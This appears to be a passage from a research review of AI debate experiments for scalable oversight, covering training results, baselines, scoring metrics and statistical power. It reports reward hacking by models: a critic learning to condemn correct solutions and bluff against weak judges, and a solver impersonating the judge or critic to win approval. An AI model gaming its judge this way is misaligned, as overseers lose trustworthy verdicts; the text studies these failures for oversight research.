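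Arnesen, Rein and Michael found such an effect in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to persuade a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had first tuned on human verdicts. The debates were again about hidden stories, but had two rounds. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side at the end of the debate.

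The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained model won 67%. When each model debated its own copy, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained model. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but didn't make judges more accurate.

Rebuttals don't seem to explain the gain. Judges were as accurate after one round, when debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading a single consultant.

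Training did change the evidence judges saw. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the starting model, while the trained consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' new habits also worked much more reliably than the consultants' on a different judge, GPT-4o. Training against an opponent may therefore improve what a debater learns, even if the judge gets little from the replies.

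### Selecting solutions that survive criticism

Both early experiments assigned debaters the answers to defend, so neither could show whether debate training improves a model's own answers. Three 2026 studies tested this by having a proposer write a solution and a critic attack it.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*N* selection on 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They chose questions that the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually but not always got wrong. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict on whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used its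 probability of answering "yes" as the score.

They then worked backwards through the debate. Suppose the judge scores a wrong program 0.8 and a right one 0.7 without critiques. Selection would pick the wrong program. Depending on which of three critiques the judge reads, the wrong program's score falls to 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1, and the right program's to 0.6, 0.6 or 0.5. The averages are now 0.40 and 0.57, so selection would pick the right program. It would also do so if the critic always used its most damaging critique, since the scores would be 0.1 and 0.5. For debates with a rebuttal, the researchers first worked out how well the proposer could answer each critique.

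Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grids. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy, even as the judge became more willing to accept the chosen solutions. Adding a critique reduced this overfitting to the judge on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal then raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grids but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

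On Lean, the rebuttal also made the judge accept more solutions. The judge had to predict whether a proof would pass the checker without running the checker, so it may have believed too many defences of broken proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking space equal to the length of the longest debate worked better than debate on Lean, but worse on the other two tasks.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy compared with using a typical one. The worked example suggests this may be because typical critiques already put right solutions above wrong ones, which leaves harsher critiques little to fix. In a follow-up analysis in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique mostly didn't.

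The result varied between questions, though. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they could find an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting for damaging critiques made the choice of solution worse. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small overall benefit, since estimates become noisier as they depend on fewer critiques. The critics also had no scratchpad, so they often gave the judge reason to distrust them by raising several false objections before a real one.

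### A critic that learned to mislead

Selection leaves the models unchanged, but a concurrent project by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained them. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- The judge scored the solution alone.
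- The judge scored it after a critique, for two turns in all.
- The judge scored it after a critique, a rebuttal and a reply from the critic, for four turns.
- An answer key supplied the reward, which should give about the best result available.

With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, proposer accuracy rose in every case. Accuracy with both forms of debate was between the levels reached by training without a critic and training on the answer key. When the judge was a copy of the debater model, the four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already recognise almost every correct solution.

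In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not it had found an error, and to save its attack for the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge was also swayed, but more slowly and less.

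A proposer can still improve under such a judge because training responds to the difference between how often the judge accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and then 30% and 10% after the critic becomes harsher. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but the difference is still 20 percentage points. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, the difference would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

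Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic earns its reward by getting the solution rejected, gains nothing by being honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides give their closing speeches at the same time. They aren't sure these fixes would make the method reliable, since critics might find a subtler trick after each one. Their results are preliminary, because the published curves come from one random seed and the team worked more on the debate prompts than on the prompts for training without a critic.

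### A critic that protected accuracy

Kenton and colleagues got a better result with harder problems and a stronger judge. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the debater did at first, but the debater soon overtook it.

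| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic raised the peak by only 2 points, closing a little under half of the gap to training on the answer key. Accuracy after the peak matters more because, without an answer key, developers can't see accuracy start to fall and so can't tell when to stop training. A method that keeps accuracy near its peak is useful even if the peak is only slightly higher.

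Without a critic, the solver increasingly wrote for the judge instead of working on the problem, using confident language and unjustified shortcuts. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The eighth letter has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver counted the 128 sets of earlier letters that might remain and assumed the secretary always typed the ninth letter first in the afternoon. But the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. The judge repeated the solver's steps, including the false assumption, and accepted 128.

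When a critic took part, the judge kept checking solutions step by step. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer treated three ratios of those numbers as the roots of a cubic equation and derived a minimum from a condition on the equation's derivative. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that the equation has only one real root at the claimed minimum, so no three positive numbers could produce it. The judge rejected the solution.

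The critic also raised trivial objections, such as complaints about ambiguous wording, which sometimes won it a few votes. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

Rewards also overrode instructions to the proposer. When the researchers told it to give wrong but convincing answers, training still raised its accuracy to a similar peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model instructed to deceive can learn to ignore the instruction, but this is little evidence of how training would affect a model that has learned to deceive for its own reasons.

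Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In other tests, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a small number of exploitable problems could affect a model's behaviour on many others, and best-of-*N* experiments would not show this.

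### Why critiques needed word limits

The debates worked only when critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed without these limits. One cause was that the judge favored long text. Another was that the critic could read the solution and adapt its attack to it, while the proposer had to write a solution that would withstand any critique.

Some of the critic's advantage is useful, since it pushes the proposer to write solutions that leave nothing open to attack. But if the critic wins nearly every time, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, as in the example where the judge rejects everything. A word limit restores a difference in reward by leaving the critic less room for rhetoric.

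A word limit restricts explanation as well as rhetoric. If an error appears only when two cases deep in a proof interact, 100 words may be enough to say where it is but not enough to convince a judge who can't follow the proof. The judge might then accept a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed, and training would reward the proposer for subtle errors. Accuracy peaked at similar levels under the three limits, so this drawback didn't show up clearly on competition problems. It could be greater for long research reports or large programs. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

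A separate experiment suggests that finding the error isn't the main difficulty. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed model. A critic learned fairly well to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded only for that, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. The task may have added to the problem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and pointing out a flaw doesn't settle that, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer.

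### When a rebuttal helped

Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches hardly changed the verdicts. In the Gemini training experiments, the value of a rebuttal depended on the judge. Letting the proposer answer the critique gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge. That judge was already reliable enough with the critique alone.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could barely solve the problems itself. With this judge, both the reliability of verdicts and accuracy were lowest with no critic, higher with a critique, and highest with a critique and a rebuttal. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

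Contrary to the researchers' hopes, the critic often made up errors when facing the weakened judge, and the proposer responded in its rebuttals with accusations and emphatic language. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had both the critique and the rebuttal, and the proposer's original solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues regard these results as tentative evidence for longer debates.

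It is also unclear whether the rebuttal helped by adding an argument or by changing who spoke last. A critic that bluffs loses much of its advantage if the proposer can answer. Wells and colleagues had the critic speak last in both of their formats, and the extra turns let it attack after the proposer's only rebuttal. Separating the two effects would require comparing debates of different lengths that end with the same speaker or with simultaneous speeches.

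### Training a recursive debate

None of these three studies used the recursive structure that the theory relies on. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried prover-estimator debate, in which one side estimates how likely each part of the other's argument is to be true. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on QuALITY questions, while larger models checked the smallest claims. Training pushed the estimator to match those checks and the prover to find parts where the estimator was wrong.

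The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour, and the debates didn't lead to truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can fail to find the honest strategy even when a game rewards honesty in theory, and they don't think small scale alone explains the failure. Lechner and colleagues similarly argue that research on scalable oversight should focus on what models can learn as well as what a judge can check. But the models in this experiment may be too small to break a question about a long story into sensible parts, so the experiment can't show how a capable model would behave.

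### Why did the 2026 results differ?

All three larger studies show that adding a critic can improve a proposer's answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable and whether the critic needs training.

| | Arcadia Alignment | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Selection | Training | Training |
| Task | Code, grids, Lean proofs | MATH problems | Harder competition problems |
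| Main judge | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on critiques | One to three paragraphs | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic or proposer | Critic | Critic or proposer |
| Judge exploitation by the critic | Little sign at this level of selection | Severe with the weak judge | Contained by word limits |
| Value of training or optimising the critic | Not detectable | Not tested separately | Apparently necessary |

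Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues mainly because of saturation, meaning that the task left little room for improvement. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions well, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write while reasoning. Saturation could also affect what a critic learns. If 95% of solutions are right, then in 95% of its practice debates the critic can win only by misleading the judge. If 70% are right, it gets six times as much practice at finding real errors. However, most of the solutions in the Gemini experiments were also right, so task difficulty probably explains only part of the difference.

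Turn order, which Wells and colleagues emphasise, can't be the whole explanation either, because the critic also spoke last in the two-turn Gemini debates, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Critique length is a more likely cause. A limit of 768 tokens allows nearly 600 words, about four times the longest limit in the Gemini experiments, and when the Gemini critics had no limit, they also came to dominate the debates.

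The strength of the judge probably matters most. Wells and colleagues saw slower and milder exploitation with their stronger judge, and critics in the Gemini experiments bluffed more when the judge was weaker. The Gemini comparison is especially useful because the task, debaters and word limits stayed the same. The pattern is worrying for scalable oversight, which is supposed to work when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

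The disagreement about training the critic is harder to resolve. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did as well as an optimised one, but Kenton and colleagues report that critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. The difference may come from how strongly each method optimises the proposer. Choosing among 50 solutions gives the proposer far fewer chances to get past an unchanging critic than thousands of training steps do. Arcadia's accuracy was also close to its ceiling on some tasks with a critic and a rebuttal, so a better critic could add little. However, the Gemini result on fixed critics comes from preliminary runs, and those critics were separate models, so they may have been worse for other reasons.

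All three studies used tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the researchers could see when a critic was misleading the judge, and they adjusted their methods in response. Kenton and colleagues had to find the word limits by trial and error. On tasks such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research, developers would have no direct way to notice that they had set such a limit badly. For those cases, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results with a more powerful model kept out of the training, but this would work only while developers have a more capable model that they trust.

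## Which baseline and which score show that debate helped?

The best evidence that debate helped is that judges tell right answers from wrong ones better with a debate than with only the stronger model's answer. Many studies report weaker evidence, such as judges doing better with debate than with no answer to look at, or than with a consultant who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who accepts every answer will score high if most of the answers are right.

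### The same debates against different baselines

Elasky and Nakasako ran into this problem in an earlier round of their team's experiments, reported in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026). In one format, two GPT-5-mini debaters each wrote a program and argued for it. The judge, the weaker GPT-5-nano, could accept both programs, one or neither. Any improvement over direct answering came from seeing the stronger model's answers. The judge was more accurate when it saw only the programs than after a debate. It accepted 30% of wrong programs without speeches, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, even when both are wrong. The team later blamed faulty tests for some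 of these errors, so the exact figures are doubtful.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 hidden-article debates also look good or bad depending on the comparison. Most judges were more accurate with debate than with no help or with assigned consultancy, but judges were even more accurate with open consultancy, in which the consultant was right 88% of the time.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate must have added if it does better |
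|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | Answers, evidence or arguments, in some unknown mix |
| Answer-only judging | The question and the stronger model's answer | Useful arguments |
| Assigned consultancy | Arguments for an answer picked by chance | Protection from a one-sided case, which is false half the time |
| Open consultancy | An answer, defended by the model that chose it | A useful critic |
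| Two consultants | Two separate cases, with no replies | Useful interaction between the models |
| Equal computation | The same budget, spent another way | More than the extra computation alone would buy |

### Should the consultant choose its side?

Suppose a judge always believes the consultant, and the consultant's own answers are right 80% of the time. The judge will be right 80% of the time if the consultant chooses which side to argue, and 50% of the time if a coin toss assigns the side. A debate that leaves the judge right 70% of the time would be 10 points below the first baseline and 20 points above the second.

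In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should use the harder baseline. His version includes training, which most later experiments left out. The model picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the judge's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. After training, developers use the model's answer without asking the judge. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a model with the goal of deceiving its developers gets a higher reward for choosing a true answer.

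Roger thinks a consultant free to choose which answer to defend could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge finds true arguments slightly more convincing on average, but with large random swings from question to question. In a debate, the swings decide most verdicts, so the judge is right little more than half the time. A consultant that knows the truth but can't predict the swings does best by defending the truth every time, so all its answers are right. This assumes that reading the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing they are, which Roger concedes is somewhat unrealistic. He also points out that a consultant free to choose can work through a long calculation openly and then defend the result. If a debater with an assigned side did the same, its calculation would often lead to the opponent's answer.

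A researcher from the earlier consultancy experiments replied in the comments that assigning sides makes it easier to measure how much the judge learns from the format. A judge who knows that a model is right 90% of the time can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it. The researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a model trained through debate, which would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

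Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that a lay judge who hears only one side often can't tell whether it is true. Khan could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge might accept whichever one they saw. When false arguments are as convincing as true ones, a deceptive consultant that chooses its side can mislead the judge every time, while a judge whose consultant is randomly assigned a side is right half the time. Assigning sides tests the adversarial case, in which a model argues for something false, even if current models would rarely choose to. Recchia and colleagues note that random assignment also gives experimenters as many wrong consultants to study as right ones. Even so, they want oversight methods to do better than simply deferring to the model.

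Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments come close to testing Roger's proposal, because their baseline without a critic rewarded a solver for convincing a judge of its own answer. Accuracy rose at first, as Roger would expect, and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's outputs contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Roger's example requires the judge's errors to swing unpredictably, but this solver could learn what fooled its judge.

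Studies can avoid some of this dispute by reporting judges' accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. Readers can then estimate the judge's accuracy for a consultant that is right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The estimate is rough, because a model's own mistakes tend to be on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were worse at catching a consultant's own errors than falsehoods assigned at random.

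### Spending the same computation another way

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy with one model, and the extra computation might improve the judge's score even without a debate. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant for the large Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 score rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, far below the 0.833 it reached after debate. They didn't run this check on the grid puzzles, where they found two of their three clear gains on code and grids.

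Developers could also use a better model as the judge. The larger Qwen model scored 0.801 when it judged programs without reading any arguments, close to the smaller judge's score after a full debate. Anyone who trusts the larger model to judge has little need for debate, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust that model to judge.

Even rewriting the judge's instructions can strengthen the baseline. For the large Qwen models, a simpler prompt raised the score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774, which roughly halved debate's lead. Researchers need to put as much effort into improving the baseline as into improving the debate.

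Arcadia Alignment made a stricter comparison by testing debate against a proposer with extra thinking space, which did better than debate only on Lean proofs. Equal computation is harder to define for training. In the Gemini experiments, debate took more steps to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter. The baseline without a critic wouldn't have benefited from the extra steps, because its accuracy fell with further training.

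### Accuracy, macro-F1 and correlation

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 75 are right. After a debate, the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 true positives (*TP*) | 15 false negatives (*FN*) |
| Wrong answers | 10 false positives (*FP*) | 15 true negatives (*TN*) |

Accuracy is (*TP* + *TN*) / 100, which is 75%. A judge who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also score 75%.

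Macro-F1 separates these two judges. It is the average of two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers:

F1 for right answers = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

F1 for wrong answers = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

The judge that accepts every answer scores 150/175, or 0.86, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The judge in the table scores 0.83 on right answers and 0.55 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

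The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues chose it because it uses all four cells of the table, so it falls if a model persuades the judge to accept nearly everything or a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything. They treat a falling MCC during training as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge.

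A simpler measure, Youden's *J*, is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the judge in the table, that is 80% − 40%, or 0.40.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75% | 0.43 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge after the debate | 75% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

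Macro-F1 gives a judge who tosses a coin a higher score than one who accepts every answer, even though neither knows anything about the answers. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate didn't improve their judgement. A commenter on the forum post by Elasky and colleagues raised this concern.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the large Qwen models on code, such judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so the difference in acceptance rates explains only about 1 of the 14 points. They also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For the same models, debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points and ordinary accuracy by 7.6. Debate helped by all of these measures, but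 the gain was almost twice as large by some as by others.

The MCC has a milder weakness, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. If the judge in the table still accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but 95% of the answers were right, its MCC would fall from 0.38 to 0.21. In the Gemini experiments, accuracy rose from roughly 66% to 75%. That rise would lower such a judge's MCC only from 0.40 to 0.38, so a better solver could explain only a small decline in the MCC.

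### When verdicts serve as rewards

Wrongly accepted answers do the most harm in training, so a useful score is the share of rewards that go to wrong answers. The judge who accepts everything gives out 100 rewards, 25 of them for wrong answers. After the debate, the judge gives out 70 rewards, 10 of them for wrong answers, so the share falls from 25% to 14%.

Whether debate reduces these harmful errors can again depend on the baseline. With the Claude models on grid puzzles, debate led to fewer wrong acceptances than consultancy did. But Elasky and colleagues also found that, compared with answer-only judging, the critic's opening speech made the Claude judge 33.3 percentage points more likely to accept a right grid and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. With the large Qwen models, the speech made the judge 35.0 points less likely to accept a wrong program, so debate did better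 against both baselines.

If the reward is the judge's stated probability rather than a yes or no, calibration matters too. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. The Brier score, which Jiang and colleagues use, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A stated probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues found that debate brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, while consultancy tended to raise confidence whether or not they were right. Using that extra confidence as a reward would reward a model for persuasion alone.

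Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the example above, a judge who gave every answer a 75% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, but every answer would earn the same reward.

### The share of the gap recovered

Kenton and colleagues summarise their main training result as a 45% recovery of the performance gap. They divide debate's improvement over training without a critic by the improvement from training on the answer key:

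(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Unlike the 2.1-point gain alone, this percentage reflects how much room there was to improve. But it depends heavily on the accuracy reached by training with the answer key, so a reader needs both figures. The same 2.1 points would be 88% of the gap if that training had reached 75.0%, but only 12% if it had reached 90%.

The formula also compares each method at its peak, so the 45% figure doesn't reflect that accuracy held up after the peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider the more important benefit.

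### Scoring a method by what it rewards

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. They describe a judge who always believes a model that chooses its own answer. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

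They propose the agent score difference, which is how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the consultant gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so the score is 0. The score stays 0 whether or not the consultant chooses its side, even though the judge's accuracy in the earlier example changed from 80% to 50%.

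In a debate with simultaneous speeches and identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter is scoring. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the agent score difference gives the same information as the judge's score. This makes judge accuracy a reasonable measure for that kind of debate, but it is misleading when researchers compare debate with formats in which the judge hears from only one model.

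Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the agents. They used squared errors to avoid infinite logarithms. Their formula simplifies to 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)], which ranges from −2 to 2.

| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, rewarding agreement with its own view | 1.24 |
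| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was small, and extra turns had no significant effect. More persuasive debaters also had larger differences, a pattern that didn't appear in consultancy. Sudhir and colleagues think consultancy did so badly because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had their own prompt, which told them their only goal was to convince the judge, so the questions may not be the cause.

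The logarithmic and squared versions can give different results. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to true answers and 0.7 to false ones, and a harsh critic lowers these to 0.3 and 0.1. The squared version stays at 0.4, while the logarithmic version rises from 0.25 to 1.10, which would suggest that oversight had improved a lot. If the reward is the judge's probability itself, the squared version is the better guide, because the reward for telling the truth is still 0.2 higher than the reward for lying.

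Both versions rely on current models to lie convincingly when told to, and both are averages. Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at a method's worst cases, because one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could let a model copy itself to somewhere its developers can't control it.

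## How can a real effect be told from chance?

With around 100 questions or people per format, an experiment can reliably detect only large gains from debate, of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gain requires many more questions, or testing both formats on the same questions. Most published error bars also account only for chance in which questions were used. A different prompt or training run can change the result by more than those error bars show.

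### How many verdicts are enough?

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That probability is the *p*-value. Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and 80% is the usual target. For that target, the number of verdicts needed in each format is roughly

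*n* = 7.85 × *V* / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference and *V* measures how much chance affects one comparison. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% power.

Suppose judges are right 70% of the time without debate and 75% with it. If each format gets its own questions, *V* is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.40, and the experiment needs about 1,250 verdicts per format. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take only about 290 per format, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

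If both formats are tested on the same questions, *V* is roughly the share of questions answered correctly in only one format. When that share is 15%, about 470 questions are enough. About 47 would be answered correctly only with debate, about 23 only with the other format, and the remaining 400 would have the same result in both. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some questions being easier than others, whatever the format.

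Real verdicts can overlap even more. For the gpt-oss models, Elasky and colleagues found that 92% of verdicts were the same after consultancy and after debate. With only 8% differing, about 250 questions would be enough to detect a 5-point gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because they add precision without requiring more data.

### Paired tests and the paired bootstrap

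The analysis has to use the pairing too. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard method is McNemar's test, which considers only the verdicts that changed and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 19 people switched from wrong to right after a debate and 4 switched from right to wrong. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time.

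Macro-F1 can't be tested this way because it isn't an average over questions, so Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. If there are 976 problems, the computer draws 976 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some problems appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates macro-F1 for the debate verdicts and the consultancy verdicts on the problems drawn, and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well.

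| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's macro-F1 lead over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The Qwen and Gemini pairings at the top have the same estimated gain, but the Gemini interval is more than twice as wide because the Gemini pairing had only about 120 grid puzzles, while the Qwen pairing had nearly 1,000 programming problems. The Gemini result is consistent with a true gain of 7 points or of 20.

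*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual bell-curve approximation makes results from small experiments look more certain than they are. If a judge gets all of five questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the judge could never be wrong. The Wilson interval, a better method for small counts, gives a range of 57% to 100% for the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues report this same range for a check in which a second model agreed with their dataset reviewer on all five transcripts.

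### Repeated verdicts are not new questions

Suppose an experimenter has 100 questions, generates four debates on each, and collects 400 verdicts. If a question is misleading, all four debates on it may mislead the judge. The formula for correlated votes applies here too. With *m* verdicts per question and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *N* verdicts carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

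independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 400 / 2.5, or 160. Generating more debates on the same 100 questions could never raise it above 200. Miller reports that, on some popular evaluations, allowing for related questions made the standard error more than three times as large.

When both formats use the same questions, the relevant correlation is among the differences between formats on each question. A question may be hard in all eight of its transcripts without favouring either format, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. The experimenter can avoid estimating the correlation by first averaging each format's verdicts on each question, or by bootstrapping whole questions with all their transcripts and verdicts.

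Debate studies can generate a lot of text from few questions. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by model judges, all on 100 subtopics within ten topics. Arcadia Alignment generated more than 52,000 texts per question but had only 28 questions, ten of them on programming. Its estimates for each question are therefore fairly precise, but they provide little evidence about how other questions would turn out. For this reason, its bootstrap draws questions first, then solutions to each question, then critiques of each solution.

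Even a weak correlation within groups can matter when the groups are large. Carro and colleagues used ordinary paired tests for single model judges because the correlation between verdicts on the same topic was at most 0.04. With 198 verdicts spread over ten topics, a correlation of 0.04 would still leave only as much information as about 113 independent verdicts. The loss may be smaller for changes in accuracy, which their tests measured. Carro and colleagues treated each chat room as a unit when people had discussed a debate together. They calculated each room's net change in correct answers and compared the total with the totals produced by randomly reversing the sign of each room's change.

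Judgements can also be clustered by judge. In the main human test by Khan and colleagues, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions, so one unusually good judge or one odd question could affect dozens of verdicts. Treating the 953 judgements as independent will understate the uncertainty about how other people would do on other questions. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues asked one model judge for eight verdicts on each debate, which gives a steadier reward but adds no new questions or judges.

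### Training runs and the best checkpoint

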